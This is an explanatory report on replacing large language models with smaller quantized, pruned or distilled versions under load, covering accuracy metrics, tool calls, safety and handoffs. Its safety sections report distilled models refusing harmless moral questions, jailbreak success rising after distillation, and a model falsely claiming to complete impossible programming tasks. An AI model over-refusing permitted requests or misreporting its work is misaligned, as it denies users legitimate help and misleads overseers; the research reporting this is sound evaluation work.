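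KL divergence is harder to interpret. When the disturbance is small, the number of changed tokens grows with the square root of the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the changes. The number of changes also depends on how the divergence is spread across tokens. Suppose two models have the same average divergence of 0.01, but one differs from the original by 0.01 on every token, while the other differs by 1 on one token in a hundred and matches it exactly elsewhere. The first may change several per cent of tokens, while the second can change at most 1%.

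Within a single model and text, KL divergence still ranked the compressed copies almost perfectly by how many tokens changed. But across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11% of the pairs compared, whereas this happened in only 1% of pairs with total variation. Operators therefore shouldn't compare KL figures from different reports.

Most of this evidence concerns quantization and pruning (removing weights or setting them to zero). Felicio did not test distillation directly, but 20 of the comparisons paired a large model with a smaller one from the same family. In those comparisons, which used only school maths problems, total variation predicted how often the two models' most likely tokens differed, with an average error of 3.6%.

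One comparison suggests that a teacher and student differ mostly at a minority of token positions. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examined 5.24 million token positions in a student's solutions to maths problems before distillation. The teacher and student preferred different tokens at 14% of positions, and a fifth of the positions accounted for 94% of the divergence. In a case like this, the average divergence over the whole text would be a poor guide to how many tokens differ. The figures don't show how much of this gap distillation closes.

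### Whether the change is for the worse

A measure of distance from the large model does not show which model is right. Felicio pruned two copies of Gemma 3 4B, each with a different method, until both had a divergence of 0.10 from the original. Nearly the same share of tokens changed in each copy, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If *V* is the number of flips among *N* items and *f* is the fraction that are improvements, then

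new score = old score + *V*(2*f* − 1)/*N*

In the insurance example, *f* is 0.4, so the new score is 0.90 + 100 × (−0.2)/1,000 = 0.88. Even a large *V* barely changes the average score if *f* is close to one half.

They applied this to 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a programming model. Across each full set, versions with a higher KL divergence had lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, which an operator would consider using, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24. In these groups, KL divergence still tracked the number of flips but had little connection with their direction. The groups contained only 17 and 16 versions, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

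The direction of a change may be harder to predict for some tasks than for others. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that one different step can spoil a maths solution, whereas many different programs can solve the same programming problem. On programming problems that exactly one of two quantized models solved, the model with the lower divergence on that problem was the successful one only 42% to 49% of the time. The researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, and every pair included a ByteShape quantized model, so an independent repeat would be useful.

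An operator can use divergence to reject badly damaged candidates with little effort. Choosing between the good ones requires testing them on questions from the service's own work that have known answers.

### What quantized and pruned models lose first

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested eight models on 16 short-answer tasks while damaging the models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights, and three were standard pruning and quantization methods. Within each model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order regardless of the method. Tasks on which the intact model preferred the right answer by only a narrow margin tended to fail first.

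In Wang and Bagci's tests, damaged models lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones. When a damaged model named the wrong capital city, it usually named one that appears more often in text than the correct one. A damaged model might similarly replace an unusual insurance exclusion with the standard one, although Wang and Bagci did not test this.

Under compression, written-out answers were about 1.4 times as fragile as answers chosen from a list, and answers written in JSON, a strict data format, were 2.1 times as fragile. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a compressed model look safer than it will be in a service that writes text or fills in forms.

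These findings apply to short answers. On long reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling, only 10 of 16 task-model combinations kept their expected rank. Pruning also made multi-step reasoning more fragile.

### What distilled models lose

*UniComp* (2026) compared pruned, quantized and distilled models across several kinds of task. Minitron-Depth, which NVIDIA made by removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and then distilling the result, retained 92% of the original's score on knowledge tests but only 47% on reasoning. Distilled and pruned models also did much worse at following instructions and in languages other than English. The quantized versions retained more than 97% on knowledge but lost some performance on hard reasoning and multilingual tasks.

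The contrast between knowledge and reasoning may partly reflect the tests. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest format for a degraded model, and guessing among four options scores 25% on average. A model whose score falls from 65% to 60% on such a test keeps 92% of its score, but only 87.5% of its margin above guessing.

Other distilled models show a similar split, with exceptions. Zhan and colleagues' Qwen students improved on exam questions but got worse at maths. By contrast, the nested 6-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose training included long reasoning texts, stayed within about a point of its full-size version on MATH-500. Loss of reasoning ability is a serious risk of distillation, but how much is lost depends on the training and on how hard the problems are, so an operator has to measure it for the particular student.

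Distillation can also make a model less responsive to the evidence in its input. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) asked models to assign codes to written notes, then edited the evidence so that a different code became correct. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, switched to the new code alone in 45% of its answers to the edited notes. Students trained with the paper's own method did so in 8% to 10%. The teacher gave the right code for both versions of a note 33% of the time, and these students did so about 5% of the time.

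A student with this weakness could do well on ordinary claim files, because the usual answer is correct for most of them. Its errors would appear when one unusual detail should change the decision. Evaluators can look for these errors by writing pairs of files that differ only in that detail and checking whether each model changes its answer when it should. An average score on unrelated files would not reveal the problem.

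### Tool calls, where the larger model does not always win

A model that uses tools writes a structured instruction, such as a request to look up a policy or make a payment, and other software carries it out. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, ran eight models on more than 12,000 such tasks. The models include small siblings in OpenAI's GPT family, whose origin the paper does not describe, so the results are not evidence about distillation. These are the scores for the six GPT models. The last column covers only the multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which these tasks require tool calls over several turns of a conversation:

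| Model | Price per million output tokens | All tasks | Berkeley multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $15.00 | 82.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | $14.00 | 83.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $4.50 | 81.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.00 | 78.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | $1.25 | 78.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | $0.40 | 80.0% | 55.4% |

The most expensive model did not have the highest overall score, and GPT-5-nano beat GPT-5-mini at a fifth of the price. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because the more expensive models tended to elaborate, which sometimes broke the strict format of a tool call. The models also failed on different tasks. On nearly 7% of tasks, GPT-5.3-chat failed and at least one other model succeeded. Always picking a model that succeeded, where one existed, would have raised accuracy to 90.3%.

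GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.4-nano by 12 points on the Berkeley multi-turn tasks, compared with 3 points overall. These tasks barely affect the overall scores because they make up only 148 of the 12,267 tasks, and the small number also makes the exact gap uncertain. The test supplied the correct earlier calls at each turn, so a model never had to continue from its own mistakes. In a real task those mistakes would accumulate. If each turn succeeded independently at the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would complete a three-turn task 39% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 22%.

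Scores for tool calls depend heavily on the software that marks them. A widely used checker accepted only 35% of GPT-5.3-chat's calls, partly because it rejected lists in a different order. Agarwal and colleagues' corrected checker accepted 86% of the same calls. On school maths problems, Singh found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer from the same output raised one model's score from 23% to 57%. An evaluator who doesn't check the marking could mistake a change in format for a loss of ability.

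Format errors can still break a service, so they need to be counted separately. When Wang and Bagci damaged models, 68% of the resulting function-calling errors were format errors, and most of those still had the right function and arguments. Software can often detect a malformed call and have the model retry. It is much less likely to catch a well-formed call that does the wrong thing, such as selling shares the customer wanted to buy.

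## Changes in safety, refusal and confidence

Accuracy scores leave out requests that a model ought to refuse and questions beyond its knowledge. People often use the word "judgement" for the ability to handle these well. Judgement is hard to test as a single quality, but an evaluator can observe the behaviour that shows it. A model with good judgement refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, including those that only sound dangerous. It tells the user when it doesn't have an answer, and any confidence it states matches how often it is right. It also treats people from different groups alike and corrects its own errors before it finishes an answer.

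### Confidence and the errors nobody checks

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In the earlier insurance example, the large model answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the smaller one 880. Suppose the large model gave 800 answers with 95% confidence, of which 760 were right, and 200 with 70% confidence, of which 140 were right. It is calibrated at both levels. If the smaller model gave all 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, it is overconfident, because only 88% were right.

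The insurer has an employee check every answer with a stated confidence below 80%. When the large model answers, the employee checks 200 answers, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones, and the other 40 errors go out unchecked. When the smaller model answers, no stated confidence falls below 80%, so the employee checks nothing and all 120 errors go out. The switch lowers the score by only two points but triples the number of unchecked errors.

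A common summary is the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*₉ / *N*) · |accuracy₉ − confidence₉|

Here *n*₉ is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. The error is 0 for the large model and |0.88 − 0.95| = 0.07 for the smaller one. If the smaller model stated 88% every time, its error would also be 0, but the employee could not tell which answers were doubtful. An evaluator therefore also has to check whether the model gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

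### What reasoning distillation changed

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied how a chat model's behaviour changes when developers turn it into a reasoning model. They compared four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models of the same sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. The results therefore don't show how the distilled models differ from DeepSeek-R1 itself, which is the kind of difference a user would encounter when a service switches to a distilled model under load.

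These are the averages for each group:

| Behaviour | Ordinary small models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers, instructions that encourage bias in general | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Toxicity score, instructions that forbid toxic text | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| Declining questions about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
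| Refusing harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Leaking personal data, after examples of leaking it | 96.5% | 49.7% |

In the stereotyping test, the models had to agree or disagree with about 3,460 statements about groups of people, and another language model judged their answers. In the toxicity test, they continued 1,200 offensive passages, and an automated service scored the continuations. Toxicity hardly changed, but stereotyped answers at least doubled. A substitute model that passes a test for offensive language can therefore still treat groups differently.

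The questions about recent events came from news published between August and December 2025, after every model's training data ended. The ordinary models declined only a quarter of them, and the distilled models tried to answer more than nine in ten. Models in the same study that had learned from a curated set of written reasoning examples declined 77% of these questions, but they also declined 74% of the questions from 2023, which fell within the period their training covered. A high rate of "I don't know" is therefore reassuring only if the model still answers the questions it can.

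The distilled models refused about a third of the moral questions, which described a short scenario and asked whether the person's behaviour was wrong. On a set of harmful requests, 20% of attacks failed against the distilled models, compared with 80% against the ordinary ones. Distillation seems to have made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since a general increase or decrease in caution would have moved both kinds of refusal in the same direction. The refusal rate on moral questions may not carry over to other harmless requests, because a demand for a one-word moral verdict is unusual. The greater tendency to refuse may also explain why the distilled models leaked less personal data.

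Anyone who chose a substitute by its maths score would have missed this, because the reasoning models in the study solved 71% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 50% for the ordinary models.

Kini and colleagues propose KL divergence from the original chat model as a warning sign of such changes, but their distillation results only weakly support this. The smallest distilled model had a divergence of about 357 on toxicity prompts with neutral instructions and 12 on questions about recent events. Yet the four distilled models showed almost no change in toxicity, and declined to answer the questions about recent events two thirds less often. This mismatch arises partly because the researchers added up the divergence over each whole answer, so tasks with long answers produce higher values. A model trained by reinforcement learning had nearly the same divergence on the toxicity prompts (346),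 but models trained that way had an average toxicity score of 31%, compared with 20% for the distilled models.

### Distilling a teacher's refusals

Including the teacher's refusals in the training data may not prevent such losses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, and the students became less safe. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, then trained three small models on its answers. They froze the students' original weights and trained only small added matrices, equal to about 0.5% of the parameters.

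The researchers then tested the students on 3,150 jailbreak prompts, which try to get harmful content out of a model. The same prompts succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time. These are the success rates against the students:

| Student | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

When the training was repeated with different random seeds, the overall rise for Llama was not statistically significant, but the rises for Gemma and Qwen were, averaging 19.7% and 8.6%. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades differed from human judgements in about 5% of a sample of 300.

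The study tested safety tuning, not switching under load, but it gives a rough idea of how much a switch could weaken safety. If a service replaced o1-mini with the distilled Gemma model, the number of such jailbreak prompts that succeed would rise from 31 to 216 per 1,000. With the original Gemma model, it would rise only to 50.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that one cause is how the teacher handled sensitive prompts. A language model classed 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. A student that imitates boundary answers may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. Removing these answers from the training data lowered the jailbreak rate for two models. The researchers also blame forgetting, since training on a narrow task can overwrite earlier skills. The students' scores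 on school maths problems fell by 5 to 8 points, which is consistent with forgetting.

The change also varied by language. For Qwen, the jailbreak rate rose from 2.7% to 4.4% across Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and from 8.0% to 14.1% across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. An operator who tested only in widely used languages would have missed most of the increase.

### Guessing and self-correction

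There is less evidence on whether ordinary distillation makes a model overconfident or worse at correcting itself. The clearest examples come from Zhan and colleagues, who deliberately altered teacher models to make them hard to learn from. The resulting students sometimes reached correct answers and then rejected them later in their reasoning. Some also repeated short phrases, and once they started, they rarely recovered within the same answer. Zhan and colleagues looked for failures on questions that the students had answered correctly before distillation, so many of these failures are unlikely to be due to missing knowledge.

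One sign of guessing is that a model gives the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts, but its most common answer is wrong. Before distillation, this was true of the Qwen student on 42% of MMLU-Pro questions. After ordinary distillation, it was true on 21% to 34%, depending on the training loss. By this measure, the student guessed less after distillation. The measure doesn't account for how confident each answer sounds, so it can't be used to tell whether the student became overconfident.

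Ordinary distillation made the students worse at answering open-ended questions, although their exam scores rose. Zhan and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, which predicts the answers people would prefer. On one set of general questions, the Gemma student's score fell from 0.99 to between 0.82 and 0.86, and the Qwen student's score also fell.

An evaluator can easily test self-correction by giving both models the same half-finished solutions to complete. Some are correct so far, and others contain a planted error. The evaluator counts how often each model introduces an error into a correct solution and how often it finds and fixes a planted one.

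### Repairing a distilled model

An operator who finds such problems could distil the model again with better examples, but someone who downloaded the model often can't, because the developer may not have released the training data. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that doesn't need that data. It uses pairs of a good and a bad answer to the same question. For example, the model should prefer "San Francisco" to "China" when asked where fortune cookies originated.

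A loss *L* measures how far the model is from preferring the good answers. Simply training on *L* could damage other skills, so the repair makes one adjusted step from the distilled weights *θ*:

*θ*(new) = *θ* − *β*(*G* + *λI*)⁻¹∇*L*

The gradient ∇*L* gives the change in weights that would increase the loss fastest, so subtracting it reduces the loss. The matrix *G*, which the researchers estimate from publicly available text, measures how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's other outputs. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the step in directions that would alter those outputs a lot. *λ* keeps the inverse stable (*I* is the identity matrix), and *β* sets the overall size of the step.

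The researchers tried this on six student models with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured the log-odds between good and bad answers, where lower is better. The log-odds improved by 5% to 9% for moral statements and by 2% to 6% for truthfulness. Perplexity on other text rose by at most 1.6% and sometimes fell slightly.

These percentages are hard to interpret. In the best result for truthfulness, the log-odds fell from 5.25 to 4.93, a 6% drop that lowers the odds themselves by about a quarter. Neither figure shows how often the repaired model would write a true answer, and Shubham and colleagues left tests of open-ended writing to future work. They also reported no scores for the teachers, so we can't tell how much of the lost performance the repair recovered. The largest student was smaller than any that Kini and colleagues tested, and far smaller than a model an insurer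 would probably use.

### Main and mini versions of GPT-5

Commercial model families offer evidence from models that people have used. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it trained both gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to reason through reinforcement learning. In describing their training, it doesn't mention whether the larger model was also used as a teacher for the smaller one. Comparing them therefore gives evidence about how large and small models in the same family differ, but it may not be evidence about distillation.

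The earlier comparison on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, looks different with two more small models beside it. The last column is the remainder after right and wrong answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| o4-mini (the previous mini) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

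The two mini models answered nearly the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. On accuracy alone, o4-mini, the older model, would rank slightly higher. OpenAI had worked on reducing false statements in the GPT-5 models, so the difference in wrong answers probably comes from training rather than size.

Even the newer mini got 54% of its attempted answers wrong, against 42% for the large model. In a service where a person handles every "I don't know", the switch would also increase these cases from 5 to 52 in 100, at a time when the service is already busy.

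The mini did slightly better than the large model on requests for dangerous biological information. It responded safely to 93.6% of difficult prompts written by specialists, compared with 92.1% for the large model, and to 96.8% of prompts resembling real traffic, compared with 95.7%. OpenAI published these figures without sample sizes, and gaps of about one point are too small to rank the two models. The figures do show that a smaller model is not necessarily less safe on a risk its developer trained it to handle.

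A larger gap appeared between gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most ChatGPT questions without long reasoning. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave an unsafe response 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI partly credits reasoning for better resistance to such attacks, because it lets a model work through the safety rules before answering. A service that saves computing power with a model that reasons less may therefore lose some of this protection, and the loss would matter more if its router sent harmful prompts to the weaker model.

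The card has no comparison for other behaviours. OpenAI tested whether gpt-5-thinking admits that it can't complete an impossible programming task, and found deceptive responses in 17% of cases, compared with 47% for the older o3. The table has no figure for the mini, so an operator who relies on the large model's result would have to run the test again on the substitute.

### Safety classifiers that survive distillation

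OpenAI also uses separate automated monitors to screen conversations with both gpt-5-thinking and its mini version for biological threats. This kind of protection stays in place whichever model answers. Such monitors need computing power, so the operator of an overloaded service might want to distil them too.

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, found that this can work. Their teacher was Llama Guard 3 8B, an open model that classifies text as safe or as one of several kinds of harm. It labelled about 97,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller students to reproduce the labels, mainly on the 75,000 that they could use commercially. They then tested the students on prompts whose labels came from elsewhere, so a student could not score well just by copying the teacher's mistakes:

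| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The Qwen student came close to a teacher 16 times its size on both measures. Its task is much narrower than a chat model's, because it only has to choose among seven categories of harm or none, and it was trained only on examples of that choice. The researchers are all affiliated with Quickium, a technology company, so an independent repeat would be useful. Both students still let through 23% to 29% of harmful prompts, about as many as the teacher.

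False alarm rates varied far more than the main score. A student called MiniLM was nearly as good as the Qwen student at identifying the kind of harm on the benchmark's main set (0.499 against 0.503), but it blocked 20.7% of harmless prompts. Many of these prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic. Another small student blocked 49% of harmful prompts when training gave extra weight to rare kinds of harm, but only 26% without that weighting. Its false alarms also fell without the weighting, so someone who measured only false alarms could mistake the change for an improvement.

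DistilBERT takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor, and the Qwen student takes about 128 milliseconds when quantized to 8 bits, so neither needs a GPU. An operator can keep such a classifier running while the GPUs are overloaded. But it only screens prompts for harm, and can't stop the smaller model from guessing when it lacks the answer, misstating its confidence or treating two claimants differently.

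### Behaviours that need their own tests

Refusal, abstention and the treatment of groups should be tested separately from capability. The reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested were better at maths but often worse on these behaviours, and the two OpenAI mini models differed widely in abstention despite nearly equal accuracy. The case for testing calibration and self-correction rests more on how distillation works, since none of these studies compared the stated confidence of a teacher with that of an ordinary student. Both should still be measured, because errors that nobody checks can cause harm.

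An insurer could use tests like these on the large model and its substitute:

| Behaviour | What both models receive | What the evaluator counts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Requests for help with fraud, with and without jailbreaks, in every language the service supports | Requests that get harmful help |
| Answering harmless requests | Questions that sound suspicious, such as how the insurer investigates arson | Refusals |
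| Abstaining | Questions about invented policy forms, mixed with questions about real ones | Made-up answers, and refusals to answer about real forms |
| Stating confidence | Claims with known outcomes | Gap between confidence and accuracy, and errors above the threshold for human checks |
| Treating groups alike | Pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name | Pairs with different decisions, and which claimant does worse |
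| Correcting errors | Half-finished calculations, some with a planted error | Correct work spoiled, and planted errors left in place |

Tests should give both models the instructions and filters that the service uses in production. In Kini and colleagues' study, the same models gave more or fewer stereotyped answers depending on the instructions, so results from a model tested without the operator's instructions may not hold in production.

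## Switching in the middle of a conversation or task

Congestion usually starts while people are in the middle of a conversation or task. Suppose the large model is helping a clerk with a disputed storm claim. It has read the file, looked up two policy forms, concluded that an exclusion doesn't apply, and told the clerk it will work out the payment next. The service then becomes congested, and the clerk's next message goes to the smaller model.

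Switching models in the middle of a conversation or task is a handoff, in which one model continues work that another began. The smaller model inherits the visible conversation, the large model's plan and usually the results of the tool calls. It may not receive the large model's hidden reasoning, which many services keep out of the conversation. It then has the large model's conclusions without the reasons for them, so it may not detect when a new document undermines those reasons. It also can't use the large model's key-value cache, so it has to process the whole conversation from the start.

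### Rereading under load

Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, measured how long rereading takes on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. With 21,600 tokens of context, processing the prompt took about 0.15 seconds with the cache and 2 seconds without it.

In the invented fleet from the first section, the smaller model saves four seconds per request, so two seconds of rereading would halve the saving on the first turn after the switch. If 200 such conversations moved at once, ten servers would need about 40 seconds just to reread them, while the queue kept growing.

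A server can stay slow after a surge in load has ended. Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of tests on simulated agent sessions. Both runs in a pair had the same arrivals, except that one received extra sessions for five minutes. In nine pairs, only the run with the extra sessions got stuck, with throughput falling by about half and staying there for the rest of the 90 minutes. Slow answers left more sessions open at once, and their caches no longer fitted in memory. The server then had to reread almost every conversation at every turn, which slowed it further.

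Clearing the cache and interrupting the running requests, with no extra load, caused the same collapse in one of five runs. These tests did not switch models, but moving every open conversation to a smaller model resembles clearing the cache, because the smaller model starts without a cache.

Moving conversations between copies of the same model also wastes capacity. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026), a cluster could sustain 41 sessions a minute when each session stayed with the server that held its cache, and 29 when each request went to the least busy server.

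An operator can usually avoid rereading by lowering the reasoning effort or merging experts, because the same model continues with the same cache. A nested model that keeps the attention layers whole may also be able to use the large model's cache, as MatFormer's smallest version did when it drafted tokens.

### Handoff drift

Even after rereading, the smaller model has to build on answers it didn't write. Handoff drift measures how much this matters. If model A starts a conversation and model B finishes it,

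drift(A→B) = average of [score when A starts and B finishes − score when B handles everything]

Negative drift means that B does worse after A's turns than after its own.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured drift for all 72 ordered pairs of nine commercial and open models. In each pair, model A wrote the earlier turns and model B wrote only the last. They used 200 conversations from each of two tests, CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score is the word overlap between its last answer and a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds instructions that software can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword, and the conversation passes only if it satisfies all of them.

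To separate drift from chance, the researchers used a paired bootstrap. For each conversation, they subtracted the score B got on its own from the score it got after A. They then drew 200 of these differences at random, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the averages to get a 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the drift is statistically significant.

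This was true of 16 pairs on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, whereas chance alone would produce about four in each. Drift ranged from −4.5 to +4.2 points on CoQA and from −7.6 to +13.1 on Multi-IF. These are the results for switches between larger and smaller models of the same family:

| Switch before the last turn | CoQA | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-mini | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5-nano | +1.1 | +10.6 |
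| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

Only the gains of 5.1 and 10.6 points are significant at the 95% level. They suggest that a small model can benefit when a larger model starts the conversation. Part of the gain may come from the early turns, because the Multi-IF score also reflects how well the first model followed its instructions.

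A switch can show positive drift and still give users worse results than staying with the larger model. GPT-5.2 passed 47.5% of Multi-IF conversations on its own, and GPT-5-nano passed 33.3%. When GPT-5.2 started the conversations and GPT-5-nano finished them, the pass rate was 43.9%, which is 10.6 points higher than GPT-5-nano alone but 3.6 points lower than GPT-5.2 alone.

The largest drop on CoQA came when DeepSeek-V3.2 took over from GPT-5-nano, even though it could still check the passage. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a receiving model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled. In the same way, a model that takes over a claim could keep a date that the earlier model misread.

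The researchers also split drift into two parts:

drift(A→B) = *μ* + *α*(A) + *β*(B) + *ε*

Here *μ* is the average drift over all pairs. Prefix influence, *α*, is how much A's turns help or harm the models that follow. Suffix susceptibility, *β*, is how much B gains or loses when it continues from other models' turns, and *ε* is the part specific to the pair. Without *ε*, the formula predicted 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF for pairs left out of the fit. An operator with many models could therefore estimate most of the risk without testing every pair.

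The estimates carry over poorly between tasks, especially for the receiving model. Prefix influence correlated at about 0.6 between the two tests, and suffix susceptibility at only about 0.2. Chance may also inflate the differences in susceptibility, because all eight comparisons for a receiving model use the same baseline. If that baseline happens to be low, the model seems to benefit from every handoff.

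### Handing over a longer task

A model that takes over just before the last turn has little time to go wrong or to recover. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested switches during coding tasks that take dozens of steps. They paired Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Luna. The tasks were 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which runs tests to check each fix. The study concerns users who change models to save money or get better results, and it doesn't describe either smaller model as distilled.

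The switch came at one of seven points, up to the median length of the first model's runs. The receiving model always got the files as edited so far, together with the full transcript, a summary or no record of the earlier steps. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over the seven points:

| What the receiving model gets | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
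| Full transcript | 65.6% | 81.0% | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Summary by the first model | 66.8% | 79.8% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Summary by the receiving model | 63.7% | 80.4% | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| Edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| *No switch: smaller model* | 54.6% | 63.6% | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| *No switch: larger model* | 75.8% | 85.8% | 79.2% | 83.7% |

The results without a switch differ between columns because each comparison covers only tasks that were still running at the switch.

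With the full transcript, Haiku kept about half of Opus's advantage and Luna nearly four fifths of Sol's. Without it, their scores fell by 5 to 6 points. When the larger models took over from the smaller ones, they did better without the transcript, Opus by 3 points and Sol by 12. All four differences are statistically significant. A stronger model's transcript seems to help a weaker model that takes over, but a weaker model's transcript can lower a stronger model's performance.

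Summaries made little difference to the results when the smaller model took over. When Opus took over from Haiku, a summary by Haiku raised the success rate slightly and cut the average cost per task from $1.61 to $0.75. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised the success rate by about one point and did not reduce the cost.

Switching to a smaller model partway through a task saved less than the models' prices suggest. Switching from Opus to Haiku reduced the cost per task from $0.85 to $0.51, but switching from Sol to Luna reduced it only from $0.47 to $0.41. The switch to Haiku also increased the average number of steps from 35 to 58. Each step is a new request, so a congested service would receive more requests, although each would take less compute.

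The timing of the switch mattered most for Claude. Haiku kept 35% of Opus's advantage when it took over early and 61% when it took over later, after Opus had done more of the work. Luna kept about 80% either way. When the switch was from a smaller model to a larger one, switching later worked less well because the smaller model had had more time to make mistakes.

The result was different in chat. In 535 tasks, including maths, programming and database queries, the user revealed the requirements one message at a time. Starting with Opus and finishing with Haiku kept only 31% of Opus's advantage over Haiku, while the reverse order kept 86%. Only the model that finishes receives all the requirements. On database queries, switching from Opus to Haiku at the halfway point scored 50.5%, no better than Haiku alone (51.4%) and far below Opus alone (72.0%). A clerk who supplies the facts of a claim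 over several messages is in a similar position, so a switch to the small model just before the decision could lose most of the large model's benefit.

Ganz and colleagues also tested the GPT models on 200 questions that required searching the web. Starting with Sol and switching to Luna kept 57% of Sol's quality advantage and 77% of Luna's cost advantage. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, so small differences in any of these results may be due to chance.

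### Converting the cache instead of rereading

For each token so far, the cache holds keys, which later tokens use to decide how much attention to pay to it, and values, which carry the information they take from it. Another model can't read these numbers directly, but it may be possible to convert them. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, a paper from NVIDIA, did so with a linear mapping:

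cache of model B ≈ *XW* + *b*

Here *X* contains cached keys or values from several layers of model A, and *W* and *b* are numbers that stay fixed once fitted, with a separate fit for each part of B's cache. The researchers fitted them by running both models on 500 web texts and using ridge regression, which minimises the squared error while penalising large weights. Keys also encode each token's position, so the method removes A's position encoding before the mapping and adds B's afterwards.

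For a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, converting the cache from Qwen3 32B to Qwen3 14B took 102 milliseconds, while rereading the conversation took 501 milliseconds. At 32,000 tokens, conversion was about seven times faster than rereading, and it was up to 25 times faster when switching from 14B to 32B.

Heo and colleagues then used 100 conversations to compare the receiving model's CoQA scores with its normal scores at the same turn. When the switch was from 14B to 32B, the gap widened by 1.7 points between the first turn and the tenth. When it was from 32B to 14B, as it would be under load, the gap grew by 0.33 points a turn, or about three points over the ten turns. That is tolerable, but the gap could become large in a session of a hundred turns.

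Two of the six small-to-large pairs did much worse, keeping less than half of the receiving model's normal accuracy, and much of what remained was no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 kept 94% of its score on one multiple-choice test when the cache moved from 8B to 70B, but only 37% in the opposite direction. An operator therefore has to test the exact pair of models in the direction of the switch.

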